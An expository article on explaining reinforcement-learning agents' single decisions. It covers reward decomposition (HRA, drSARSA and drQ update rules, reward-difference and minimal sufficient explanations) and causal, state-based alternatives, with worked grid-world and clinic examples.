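# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents' choices by reward decomposition and by causal factors of the state

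## How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses, and what explaining one choice requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action is correct, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions bring the most reward over time. Most capable agents store what they have learned in neural networks, and a person cannot tell from a network's weights why the agent acted as it did. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain agents' behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 176 works that explain an agent's behaviour as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions.

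Reward decomposition explains an agent's single actions by splitting its rewards by type. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends this method so that the agent also learns which parts of its situation matter for each type of reward. Both methods explain single actions using a few ideas from reinforcement learning, and the extension also uses some causal modelling and information theory.

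### States, actions and values

Lu and colleagues test their method on Monster-Treasure, a toy world small enough to work through by hand. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 4-by-4 grid. At the start of each round, or episode, the program places a monster and a treasure at random. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of +2, and landing on the monster gives −2. Lin, Yang and colleagues had earlier used a version with the same rewards in *RD2* (2020), but their monster wanders about. In that version, the agent can land on both at once, and the rewards cancel to 0.

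The *state* is the information on which the agent bases its choice. In Monster-Treasure it consists of six numbers: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. In the standard theory, a state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that the agent needs no other memory. An *action* is one of the four moves, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

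The agent's goal is a large total of reward over time, and a designer usually makes later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *action value*, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A value-based agent estimates this number for each available action and picks the action with the highest one:

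a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose the agent stands in column 2 of the second row, with the monster directly to its left and the treasure directly to its right. Suppose also that the monster stays put, the episode ends when the agent reaches either object, γ is 0.9, and the agent plays well after its first move. The action values are then as follows.

| First move | Reward on that move | What follows | Action value |
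|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | Episode over | 2 |
| Up | 0 | Treasure two moves later | 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 |
| Down | 0 | Treasure two moves later | 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 |
| Left | −2 | Episode over | −2 |

The agent moves right. Moving up earns no immediate reward, but its value is only 0.38 lower because the agent can still reach the treasure afterwards. The gap comes entirely from discounting the delayed reward. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and moving up would be worth 0. If γ were 1, delay would not reduce a reward's value, and moving up, down or right would be equally good. An action value is therefore a forecast of all the rewards that follow from an action, which is much of why it is hard to explain.

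An agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard method, it begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the difference between what the move turned out to be worth (the reward, plus the discounted value of the best next action) and what the agent had estimated. With α at 0.5 and all estimates at 0, the first step onto the treasure raises the estimate for "right" from 0 to 1, and the second raises it to 1.5. Later updates carry the value back to cells further away, since their estimates draw on those of their neighbours.

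In Monster-Treasure, a table could hold all the estimates. With the three objects on different cells, there are 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 states, each with four values. For a video game, where the state is an image, no table is large enough, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. The network outputs the same short list of numbers for each state, but it computes them from the image through layers of arithmetic that nobody designed by hand.

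### What "why this action?" can mean

The agent moved right because 2 is larger than 1.62. In one sense that explanation is complete, but few people who ask why would accept it. The answer they would accept depends on what they want to know.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes from Hilton the observation that every "why" question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A is asking why it took road A instead of another route, and the answer may be that the other route was slower. The answer depends on which alternative the person has in mind. The agent moved right rather than left because the treasure is on the right and the monster is on the left. It moved right rather than up because going up would delay the treasure by two moves, and the monster is irrelevant to that choice.

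Once the alternative is fixed, the question can still be about three different things.

An explanation of a choice can describe the outcomes and rewards the agent expected from each action, such as getting the treasure at once, getting it later, or having a collision. Saulières groups such explanations under "expected outcomes", and reward decomposition produces them.

An explanation can identify *which features of the state led to the choice*. In the example, the positions of the agent and the treasure determine the choice. The monster's position affects how bad it would be to go left, but moving right would still be best if the monster stood anywhere else except the treasure's cell. A feature can thus affect an action's value without affecting the choice, and an explanation that confuses the two will mislead. When the state is an image, researchers usually look for these features with a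 saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that a network's output is most sensitive to. To make one, they blur or cover patches of the image and record how the output changes, trace the output's gradient back to the pixels, or read weights from an attention module inside the network.

An explanation can also cover what would have changed the choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a counterfactual explanation as a similar state in which the agent would act differently. If the agent were in column 4 instead of column 2, with the other five coordinates unchanged, the best move would change to left.

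The literature uses "counterfactual" in another sense as well. *TalkToAgent* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as an account of what would have happened had the agent behaved differently, whereas the definition above concerns what the agent would have done had the state been different. In the example, "had it gone left, it would have hit the monster" is a counterfactual in the *TalkToAgent* sense, and it is an answer about expected rewards.

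Researchers have studied some of these questions more than others. Of the 54 works on feature importance in Saulières's survey, 32 use saliency maps and only 5 construct counterfactual states. Such states are harder to construct than the grid suggests. The survey reproduces a generated screen from the game Ms. Pac-Man that was meant to show when the agent would go left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it. A network will still return an action for such a screen, but a player can't learn from it when to go left.

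### One decision or all of them, built in or added later

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision in one state, while a *global* explanation describes the policy as a whole, for instance as "heads for the treasure by the shortest path that avoids the monster". A global description can be right about nearly every state but wrong about the one in which something went badly, and many correct local explanations need not yield a general rule. The approach of Lu and colleagues has elements of both. Training uses the agent's whole experience to find which parts of a state matter, and a user then applies the result to one decision at a time.

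An explanation can be *post-hoc*, produced by a separate procedure run on a finished agent, or *intrinsic*, drawn from the agent's own workings. Some post-hoc procedures work on any agent, including one that wasn't designed to be explained. But a plausible post-hoc explanation can fit what the agent did without matching how it got there. Intrinsic explanations avoid some of that risk, but they require building the agent for them from the start, and it may then behave differently than it would have with ordinary training.

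Saulières uses "built-in" for a policy that a person can interpret because of its form, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. Lu and colleagues use the term more loosely. They do not count reward decomposition as post-hoc, because the agent learns from the separate rewards, although a neural network still computes each value. A person can see the parts of such an agent's forecast but not how the network computed them.

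### Seeing and setting

Questions about what led to a choice, or what would have changed it, are causal, and correlations alone may not answer them. The usual formal tool is the *structural causal model*. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) define it in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* as having four parts: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each of these that computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

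The first example is a clinic. The background variable U is a patient's age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The physician gives treatment 1 to patients with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the older ones. On treatment 0, a patient recovers if U is below 0.4. On treatment 1, the threshold is lower by a fixed amount, assumed here to be 0.2, so a patient recovers only if U is below 0.2. Treatment 0 is better because everyone who recovers on treatment 1 would also recover on treatment 0, as would some others.

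Someone who only watches the clinic will conclude the opposite. All the patients on treatment 0 are over 0.8, so none of them recover. Of those on treatment 1, a quarter do (the ones below 0.2, out of all those below 0.8). Now let someone override the physician and give every patient treatment 0. Recovery no longer depends on whom the physician would have picked, and 40 percent of patients get well. If everyone receives treatment 1 instead, 20 percent do. In symbols, with X for the treatment and Y = 1 for recovery,

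P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4.

The expression do(X = 0) stands for an *intervention*, which replaces the function that normally determines X with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. The two probabilities differ because age influences both treatment and recovery, and the intervention removes age's influence on treatment.

The same problem arises when explaining an agent from records of its behaviour. Suppose the Monster-Treasure program always placed the monster and the treasure on opposite sides of the agent. In the records, "monster on the left" and "treasure on the right" would each perfectly predict a move to the right, so one could not tell from the records whether the agent was chasing the treasure, fleeing the monster or doing both. To find out, one would have to change the monster's coordinates, keep the treasure where it is and see whether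 the agent still moves right.

Bareinboim and colleagues place imagining on the third level of a hierarchy, above seeing and doing. Imagining covers questions about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether braking hard prevented an accident. "What would have changed this choice?" is a question of that kind. Such questions are hard to answer about patients, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. With a trained agent, an experimenter can run it on the same state as often as needed with one thing altered, but has to check that the altered state could occur in the game.

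### Measuring information in bits

To say that part of a state contains "enough" information for a prediction, or that two parts "share" information, one needs a measure. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

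*Conditional entropy*, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after one learns Y. Let X be the roll of the die and Y whether the number is odd or even. Whichever Y turns out to be, three equally likely numbers remain, so H(X | Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Mutual information* is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here the mutual information is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. For two independent dice it is 0, because knowing one roll doesn't help predict the other.

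In the grid, suppose someone knows where the agent is and that it is about to step right onto a neighbouring cell, but knows only that the treasure is equally likely to be in any of the other 15 cells. The step earns +2 with probability 1/15, so the entropy of that reward is about 0.35 bits. Learning the treasure's two coordinates reduces the entropy to 0. Lin and colleagues use conditional entropy in this way to define which coordinates a reward depends on. For the monster's penalty, the coordinates of the agent and the monster are enough, and the treasure's coordinates add no information.

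Mutual information alone cannot establish causation, because it is symmetric, with I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), and measures dependence whatever its source. In the clinic, treatment and recovery share information partly because age affects both. In the grid where the monster and treasure are always on opposite sides, the monster's position shares as much information with the agent's move as the treasure's does, even if the agent ignores the monster.

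## Theory: splitting an agent's values by type of reward

In Monster-Treasure, moving up is worth 1.62 and moving left is worth −2, but we can't tell from either number which object it comes from. A value of 0 could mean that the agent expects to reach nothing, or that it expects a treasure and a collision whose rewards cancel out. The game's program computes the two rewards separately but gives an ordinary agent only their total. With reward decomposition, the agent also receives each reward separately.

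### Component values and why they add up

A designer first names the types of reward, or *reward channels*. Monster-Treasure has one for the treasure and one for the monster. After each move the agent receives a list of numbers (a vector) with one entry R_c(s, a) for each channel c. Its total reward is the sum of the entries:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

The agent still tries to maximise the total reward, but it can now forecast each channel separately. The *component value* Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from channel c if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In the earlier example, where the monster is directly to the agent's left and the treasure directly to its right, the component values are as follows.

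| First move | Treasure channel | Monster channel | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Up or down | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Left | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Right beats left on both channels, but it beats up on the treasure channel alone.

Each row adds up to the action value, and this is true in general. Let r_c(t) be what channel c pays at step t, and let E stand for the average over everything random in the world or the policy. Then

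Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c r_c(t)] = Σ_c E[Σ_t γᵗ r_c(t)] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The channels don't have to be independent of each other. They do have to share one discount factor, and every component value has to refer to the same policy. If one component described an agent that turns left next and another described an agent that turns right, their sum would be the value of no policy at all.

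The vector formulation is still the usual one. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, uses it to introduce reward decomposition. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) had agents learn the channels from the total reward alone, but the methods below need a designer to supply the channels.

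A value can also be split by time. The 1.62 for moving up consists of no reward on the first two moves and a discounted treasure on the third. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits values by time and treats this split as independent of any split by reward type, so the two can be combined. *TalkToAgent* offers both. A language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the function to return them separately. The system can then break a value down by part or by time. This saves the designer some work, but the choice of channels depends on how the language model interprets the code.

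### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers split rewards into parts for many years before anyone used the parts to explain an agent's choices. In 2003 Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, in which each subagent learns action values for its own part of the reward. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

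*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called HRA, again to improve performance. A network has trouble learning a value that depends on many things at once, but the reward for one pellet in Ms. Pac-Man depends only on where the player and that pellet are. The team counted on the order of 10⁷⁷ states in the full game, but about 1,000 for each of the roughly 1,800 small forecasts that their agent learned. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning method, though it also relied on hand-coded knowledge of the game's objects.

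In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues put the split to a new use, explaining a program's choices. In the programs they studied, the programmer leaves some choices open and reinforcement learning fills them in. The programmer labels each reward with a type, so a user can ask why the program chose one option over another and get an answer in terms of those types. For learning, they used Russell and Zimdars's method, since the two set-ups are identical when each subagent stands for a type of reward.

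Explaining an agent's choices with these values requires the value for each type of reward to be right, whereas acting well only requires their sums to rank the actions correctly. A year later, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues examined whether the existing learning rules met this requirement and found that two of them could produce misleading values for individual reward types.

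### Three update rules that differ in one term

All three rules extend the Q-learning update to channels. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r_c from channel c and lands in s′, it corrects that channel's estimate:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

The future reward depends on what the agent does in s′, so the rule must include an assumption about the next action a′. HRA, drSARSA and drQ ("dr" stands for "decomposed reward") differ only in that assumption.

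| Rule | Next action a′ | What Q_c comes to predict |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Q_c(s′, a′), picked separately for each channel | What channel c would pay if the agent pursued that channel alone |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes next, including random trial moves | What channel c pays while the agent is still exploring |
| drQ | The action with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′), the same for every channel | What channel c pays when the agent follows its best overall policy |

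A small example shows the difference. In state s′, going left yields 10 in gold and going right yields 8 in treasure, and either move ends the episode. One move earlier, the agent can either go to s′ for no immediate reward or take a guaranteed 12 in gold and end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent in s′ can collect only one of the two prizes, so s′ is worth 10. HRA picks the next action separately for each channel. It computes the gold value for a move left, which gives 10, and the treasure value for a move right, which gives 8, for a total of 18. drQ uses the action with the higher total for both channels. That action is left, so the gold value is 10 and the treasure value is 0.

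For drSARSA the answer depends on how much the agent explores. Suppose it picks a random move one time in ten and the best move otherwise. It then goes right in s′ 5 percent of the time, and the channel values are 9.5 and 0.4. Multiplying all these numbers by the discount factor, 0.9, gives the value of going to s′.

| Rule | Gold | Treasure | Value of going to s′ | Choice against a sure 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
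| HRA | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | Goes to s′ |
| drSARSA | 8.55 | 0.36 | 8.91 | Takes the 12 |
| drQ | 9 | 0 | 9 | Takes the 12 |

HRA wrongly chooses to go to s′, and the explanation of that choice is misleading. Compared with taking the reward of 12, going to s′ looks 3 worse on gold and 7.2 better on treasure, so the agent appears to go there for the treasure. Once it arrives, it compares 10 for gold with 8 for treasure, turns left and takes the gold. The explanation accurately reflects the agent's comparison of 16.2 with 12, but it is wrong about what the agent will collect.

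The error comes from swapping a maximum and a sum. For any state,

Σ_c maxₐ Q_c(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

and the two sides are equal only when a single action is best for every channel. HRA therefore overestimates the states in which the rewards pull in different directions, and those are the states in which a person would most want to see the trade-off.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same error can make an agent wait forever and collect nothing. Suppose that the agent in s′ can also wait. Waiting leads back to s′, which HRA values at 18, so it values waiting at 16.2 and taking the gold at 10. The agent therefore keeps waiting. With these prizes, this happens at any discount factor between 10/18 (about 0.56) and 1. The team saw the effect in Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with a separate channel for each possible fruit.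 With a discount factor of 0.9, the character walked to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4 it played almost perfectly, because distant fruits then counted for too little to keep it there.

Van Seijen and colleagues knew that their sum was generally not the true value, but they settled for a good policy rather than the best one because the separate values were easier to learn. Their best results came from another variant, in which every channel's values are computed as if the agent will move at random from s′ on. Those component values do add up, because they all refer to the same policy, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. As explanations, they would describe what an agent moving at random could expect. In the gold-and-treasure state they would be 5 and 4, although the agent always takes the gold.

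The fault in drSARSA is milder. Its component values are correct for the policy the agent follows during training, including random moves. People usually switch off the random moves when they deploy the agent, and the 0.36 for treasure in the example then refers to something that never happens. The difference can be large next to a cliff, because the agent sometimes steps over the edge while exploring but not after exploration is switched off. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration isn't an easy remedy, because an explanation compares the chosen action with a rejected one, and the agent only learns what rejected actions are worth by trying them.

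### When drQ's component values are correct

Juozapaitis and colleagues took the rule behind drQ from a 2004 algorithm by Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis for teams of cooperating agents, again reading "agent" as "type of reward". Laroche and colleagues had already analysed the same rule under the name "empathic" planning. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), RD2, the method whose Monster-Treasure game has a wandering monster, also computes its next action this way. A proof that the individual components settle on the right values had been missing.

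Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, for agents that keep their estimates in a table, drQ's estimate for every channel, state and action converges with probability 1 to the component value under the optimal policy. The proof assumes the standard conditions for Q-learning: the agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the step sizes α must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions on α. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise die out.

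The proof first shows that the sum of the channels' values converges to the optimal action value. Because all channels assume the same next action, their updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update for the total reward, as Laroche and colleagues had already shown. The known convergence proofs for Q-learning therefore apply to the sum.

Convergence is harder to prove for the components. Proofs for Q-learning rely on the update being a contraction, which means that applying the average update to two different tables of estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size. Repeated updates can therefore converge to only one table. A single drQ channel lacks this property early in learning, because the next action assumed in its update depends on the other channels. A tiny change in the treasure estimates can flip the best overall move from left to right, and the target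 for gold then jumps from 10 to 0.

But the flipping stops in every state after a finite number of updates, because the totals converge and the table is finite. In the example, the true totals are 10 and 8, so left stays ahead once both estimates remain within 1 of the true values. After the flipping has stopped in every state, each channel estimates the value of one fixed policy, and its update is a contraction whose fixed point is the correct component value.

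The argument holds only if the best action is unique. If the treasure were also worth 10, the total would be 10 whether the agent went left or right, but the split could be 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. Each split is correct for some optimal policy, and small errors in the estimates could keep switching the agent between them. The explanation of a choice between nearly equal actions may therefore change during training while the agent's performance stays the same.

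Every channel must also receive the full state. How much gold the agent will collect depends on which way it turns, and that depends on the treasure, so the gold channel can't predict the amount without information about the treasure. Laroche and colleagues found that the convergence guarantee disappears when each channel receives only its own part of the state, although learning still converged in their experiments. So the narrow inputs that made HRA fast to train conflict with the condition that makes drQ's parts correct.

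### What changes with neural networks

For larger problems Juozapaitis and colleagues replace the table with a network for each channel, or with one network that has a separate output for each. They call the method drDQN, after DQN, the standard way to do Q-learning with networks. The agent stores its experiences, draws a random batch of them and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

(r_c + γ Q′_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a))²

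where a⁺ is the action with the highest Σ_c Q′_c(s′, a). The prime on Q′_c marks an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only now and then so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment.

The theorem doesn't cover this version. Correcting the network's output for one state also changes its output for many others, so the contraction argument fails. An agent also can't visit every state of a video game even once.

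The agent computes its action value by adding the component values, so the components always sum to the total, even when they are individually wrong. In the gold-and-treasure state, a network might output 13 for gold and −3 for treasure when the agent goes left. The total of 10 is right and the agent acts correctly, but the explanation shows a loss of treasure that can't occur. An impossible sign like this one sometimes reveals the error, and practitioners have found bugs this way. Otherwise one has to compare the component values with the rewards the agent later collects. In a small grid world where Juozapaitis and colleagues could compute the true component values, the errors of drDQN and of drSARSA's network version fell nearly to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

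The theory so far covers agents that pick the action with the highest value. In actor-critic methods, one network, the policy, picks the actions, and another estimates values to train it. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) showed how to split the values in a broad class of these methods, to help designers find out why training fails. The component values describe the signal that trained the policy, so they explain a particular choice only to the extent that the policy has learned to follow them.

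### From component values to a short list of reasons

With ten channels and four actions, a person would face 40 numbers for a single decision. Erwig and colleagues cut this down by comparing two actions at a time. Their *reward difference explanation*, or RDX, of why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ is the list of differences

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

with one entry per channel. A positive entry is a reason for a₁ and a negative entry a reason against it. The entries add up to the difference between the two action values, which is positive whenever the agent prefers a₁. In Monster-Treasure, the RDX for right over up is +0.38 for the treasure and 0 for the monster.

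An RDX can still be long, and many of its entries may be too small to matter. The *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX, keeps only the reasons that decide the comparison. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a wide aisle to a narrow one, and its designer has set penalties for five things.

| Reward channel | Wide aisle minus narrow aisle |
|---|---|
| Collisions | +6 |
| Damaged goods | +3 |
| Noise | +1 |
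| Lateness | −6.5 |
| Battery use | −0.5 |

The entries add up to +3, so the robot takes the wide aisle. The calculation begins with the total disadvantage d, the combined size of all the negative entries:

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all channels with Δ_c < 0

Here d is 6.5 + 0.5 = 7. The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of reasons that outweighs it:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

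We find MSX⁺ by adding the positive reasons, from largest to smallest, until their sum exceeds d. Collisions contribute 6, which is too little. Adding the 3 from damaged goods brings the sum to 9, which exceeds d, so MSX⁺ is {6, 3} and excludes noise.

Erwig and colleagues stopped there. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a negative part to answer the follow-up question of why the largest reason wasn't enough by itself. They define the just-insufficient advantage v as the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

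v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} |Δ_c| > v, drawn from the negative reasons

In the example, v is 9 − 3 = 6. Lateness alone is 6.5, which exceeds v, so MSX⁻ is {6.5} and excludes battery use. The robot takes the wide aisle because its expected losses from collisions and damaged goods are lower there. Fewer collisions alone would not have been enough reason, because the wide aisle makes the robot late.

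If a₁ is at least as good as the alternative on every channel, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, and both sets are empty by convention. Choosing right over left in Monster-Treasure is an example. When a decision is close, the MSX may have to include every reason, and it is then no shorter than the RDX.

In Erwig and colleagues' test world, an agent had 100 steps to collect eight fruits while avoiding lightning, with one reward channel for each fruit and one for the lightning. In one state, the agent preferred going right to going up. The disadvantages of going right totalled 0.20. The three largest advantages, each from a different fruit, totalled 0.22, which was enough to outweigh them, so those three advantages made up the explanation. When right was compared with left, an advantage of 0.14 from a single fruit outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions, one advantage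 was enough in the vast majority of cases.

An MSX that short can give a false idea of how close the decision was. For example, an action might have one reason of +10 in its favor and nine reasons of −1 each against it. The disadvantage is 9, so MSX⁺ is {10}. Removing its only member leaves v at 0, and a single −1 is enough to exceed that. The user sees +10 against −1, although the agent preferred the action by only 1. The definition guarantees that the positive reasons shown outweigh all the negative ones, including those not shown, but not by any particular margin. Someone who wants to know the margin needs the full RDX, which Juozapaitis and colleagues' interface shows alongside the MSX. The RDX and the MSX also both depend on how the designer divided the reward into channels, and the same total reward can often be divided in more than one way.

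### An earlier and stricter definition

The idea of a smallest sufficient set of reasons goes back to *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Khan, Poupart and Black explained recommendations from planning programs, which have a complete model of their world and don't need to learn it. One program advised students on which courses to take, and another guided people with dementia through washing their hands.

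Khan and colleagues write the value of the best action as a sum of terms. Each term t_i is the number of times λ_i that the program expects to reach some kind of situation (discounted if the problem uses a discount factor), multiplied by the reward r_i for being there. An explanation shows the user k of these terms, and it is sufficient if

Σ_{i≤k} t_i + Σ_{i>k} λ_i r_i(min) > Q(s, a) for every other action a

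where r_i(min) is the lowest reward that the term could have carried. The terms left out count at their worst possible value, and the explanation still has to beat every alternative.

Both requirements make explanations longer. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the sum of terms of 6, 3 and 1, each for a situation expected to occur once. Two other actions are worth 8 and 5. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the 6 alone is enough to show that the best action is better than the one worth 5, but the explanation needs both the 6 and the 3 to show that it is better than the one worth 8. If the lowest possible reward is −2, the 6 and the 3 guarantee a total of only 7, because the omitted term could be −2, so the explanation has to include all three terms.

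In return, the user gets a proof that the recommendation is the best one available, whereas an MSX compares only one pair of actions, and each further pair needs its own. Juozapaitis and colleagues defend the MSX's looser definition by arguing that an agent's preference depends on the values it predicted for the negative reasons, not on their worst cases. This seems right for explaining a learned choice, since the worst case might be something the agent never considered likely. A proof of optimality would be impossible anyway when the agent's values are only estimates.

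The strict version also gave shorter explanations in practice than the comparison suggests. Of 182 course-advising explanations, 134 needed one term and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. None of the 382 handwashing explanations needed more than six terms out of a possible 19. Explanations tended to be longer when a competing action was nearly as good.

In its basic form, this earlier method treats each state as its own component, which limits it to small problems. Erwig and colleagues describe the whole method this way, but for larger problems Khan and colleagues let the designer define several reward variables that add up to the total, such as one for each of two degree requirements, and built their terms from these variables. They had in effect split the reward by type nine years before Erwig and colleagues, though only for programs that already had a full model of their world.

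## Theory: what reward types leave unexplained about causes

The agent chooses by adding up the component values, so the explanation consists of the numbers that determined the choice. Few explanations of a neural network's choices are this direct. With a post-hoc explanation, someone first has to check whether it matches how the agent chooses.

Overwriting component values can even show which of them the agent's choice depends on. In the Monster-Treasure state with the monster directly to the agent's left and the treasure directly to its right, overwriting the treasure value for moving right with 0 lowers the total for that move from 2 to 0, and the agent moves up or down instead, for a total of 1.62. If that value is restored and the monster value for moving left is overwritten with 0, the total for left rises from −2 to 0, but the agent still moves right. Anyone who has the component values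 can work out these results by addition, but not why the network put the treasure value at 2. The network computed that value from six coordinates, and it would be the same whichever of them the network had used.

### Effects of an action and causes of a choice

A vehicle cuts in front of an autonomous car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. A passenger asks why, and the answer is that this shortens the time to the goal. The passenger then asks why changing lanes was faster, and learns that the other vehicle is slower and still braking. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this exchange to distinguish *teleological* explanations, which give an action's purpose, from *mechanistic* ones, which give its cause. Component values are teleological because they list the effects that the agent expects from each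 action, by type of reward.

Gyevnar and colleagues' system, CEMA, works out both answers from one set of simulations. It rewinds the traffic to a moment before the lane change and simulates many ways the scene could have continued. To find the purpose, it averages the car's reward of each type over the simulations with the lane change and subtracts the average over those without it. To find the mechanism, it trains a simple classifier to predict from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car changes lanes, and ranks the features by their importance to that prediction. The purpose calculation is close to an RDX, except that it compares the action with a mixture of alternatives instead of a single one. It would never identify the braking vehicle, which appears only in the mechanism calculation.

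In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction with two structural causal models. In the first, the policy is fixed and the features of the state determine the action. In the second, the current state is fixed, and the action depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values that follow from them. A single graph could include everything, but they think it would take more computation without helping to answer any further questions.

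In Monster-Treasure, one can use the state model to change the state, for example by moving the treasure to the cell above the agent, and the agent then goes up. One can use the reward model to change the reward for each object. If the treasure's reward is set to zero, moving right is no longer better than moving up or down, so the treasure's reward is a cause of the choice.

The monster's penalty is harder to classify, because right would still beat left by 2 to 0 without it. A simple removal test would therefore not count the penalty as a cause, even though the penalty would have been enough without the treasure. Nashed and colleagues handle such cases with a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A variable can count as a cause if, under some other setting of the remaining variables, its actual value still secures the outcome and changing it would undo the outcome. The penalty qualifies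 because it alone puts right ahead of left when the treasure's reward is set to 0. The RDX for right over left is consistent with this, with +2 for the treasure and +2 for the monster. Reward decomposition thus does well on questions about the reward model without needing a complete model of the world, but it cannot answer questions about the state model.

### How far the charge holds

Lu and colleagues set out to fill a gap in reward decomposition, which they say compares Q-values without showing which aspects of the state each value depends on. They add that this limits what people can do with the explanations, and that the method doesn't reveal cause and effect inside the agent's neural network.

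The criticism about the state is correct, and an example shows why it matters. Suppose again that the program always places the monster and the treasure on opposite sides of the agent, at equal distances. One agent predicts the treasure reward from the treasure's coordinates. Another uses only the monster's coordinates, since the treasure is always opposite. Both output the same component values in every state of that world, so their RDXs and MSXs are also identical. If someone then moves only the monster, the first agent still finds the treasure, but the second may walk away from it.

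The objection to the neural network is weaker, because it also applies to Lu and colleagues' own method. Their method selects the parts of the state that matter for each channel, but it still uses a network to turn those parts into values, and nobody can tell how the network does this.

They also understate what people can do with component values. Practitioners have used them to find bugs, and users can apply a saliency method to each component. Lu and colleagues did this themselves in an Atari game, where one map highlighted the scoreboard. *TalkToAgent* uses reward decomposition for questions about expected outcomes and DeepSHAP for questions about the state. Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other methods. So reward decomposition doesn't answer the question about the state, but people can still investigate it by other means.

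Those other methods have their own problems. DeepSHAP estimates *Shapley values*, which divide a network's output among its inputs. Each input's value is the change in output when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. The result depends on what replaces the inputs not yet revealed. A common choice is to average the output over the values that usually occur with the revealed ones.

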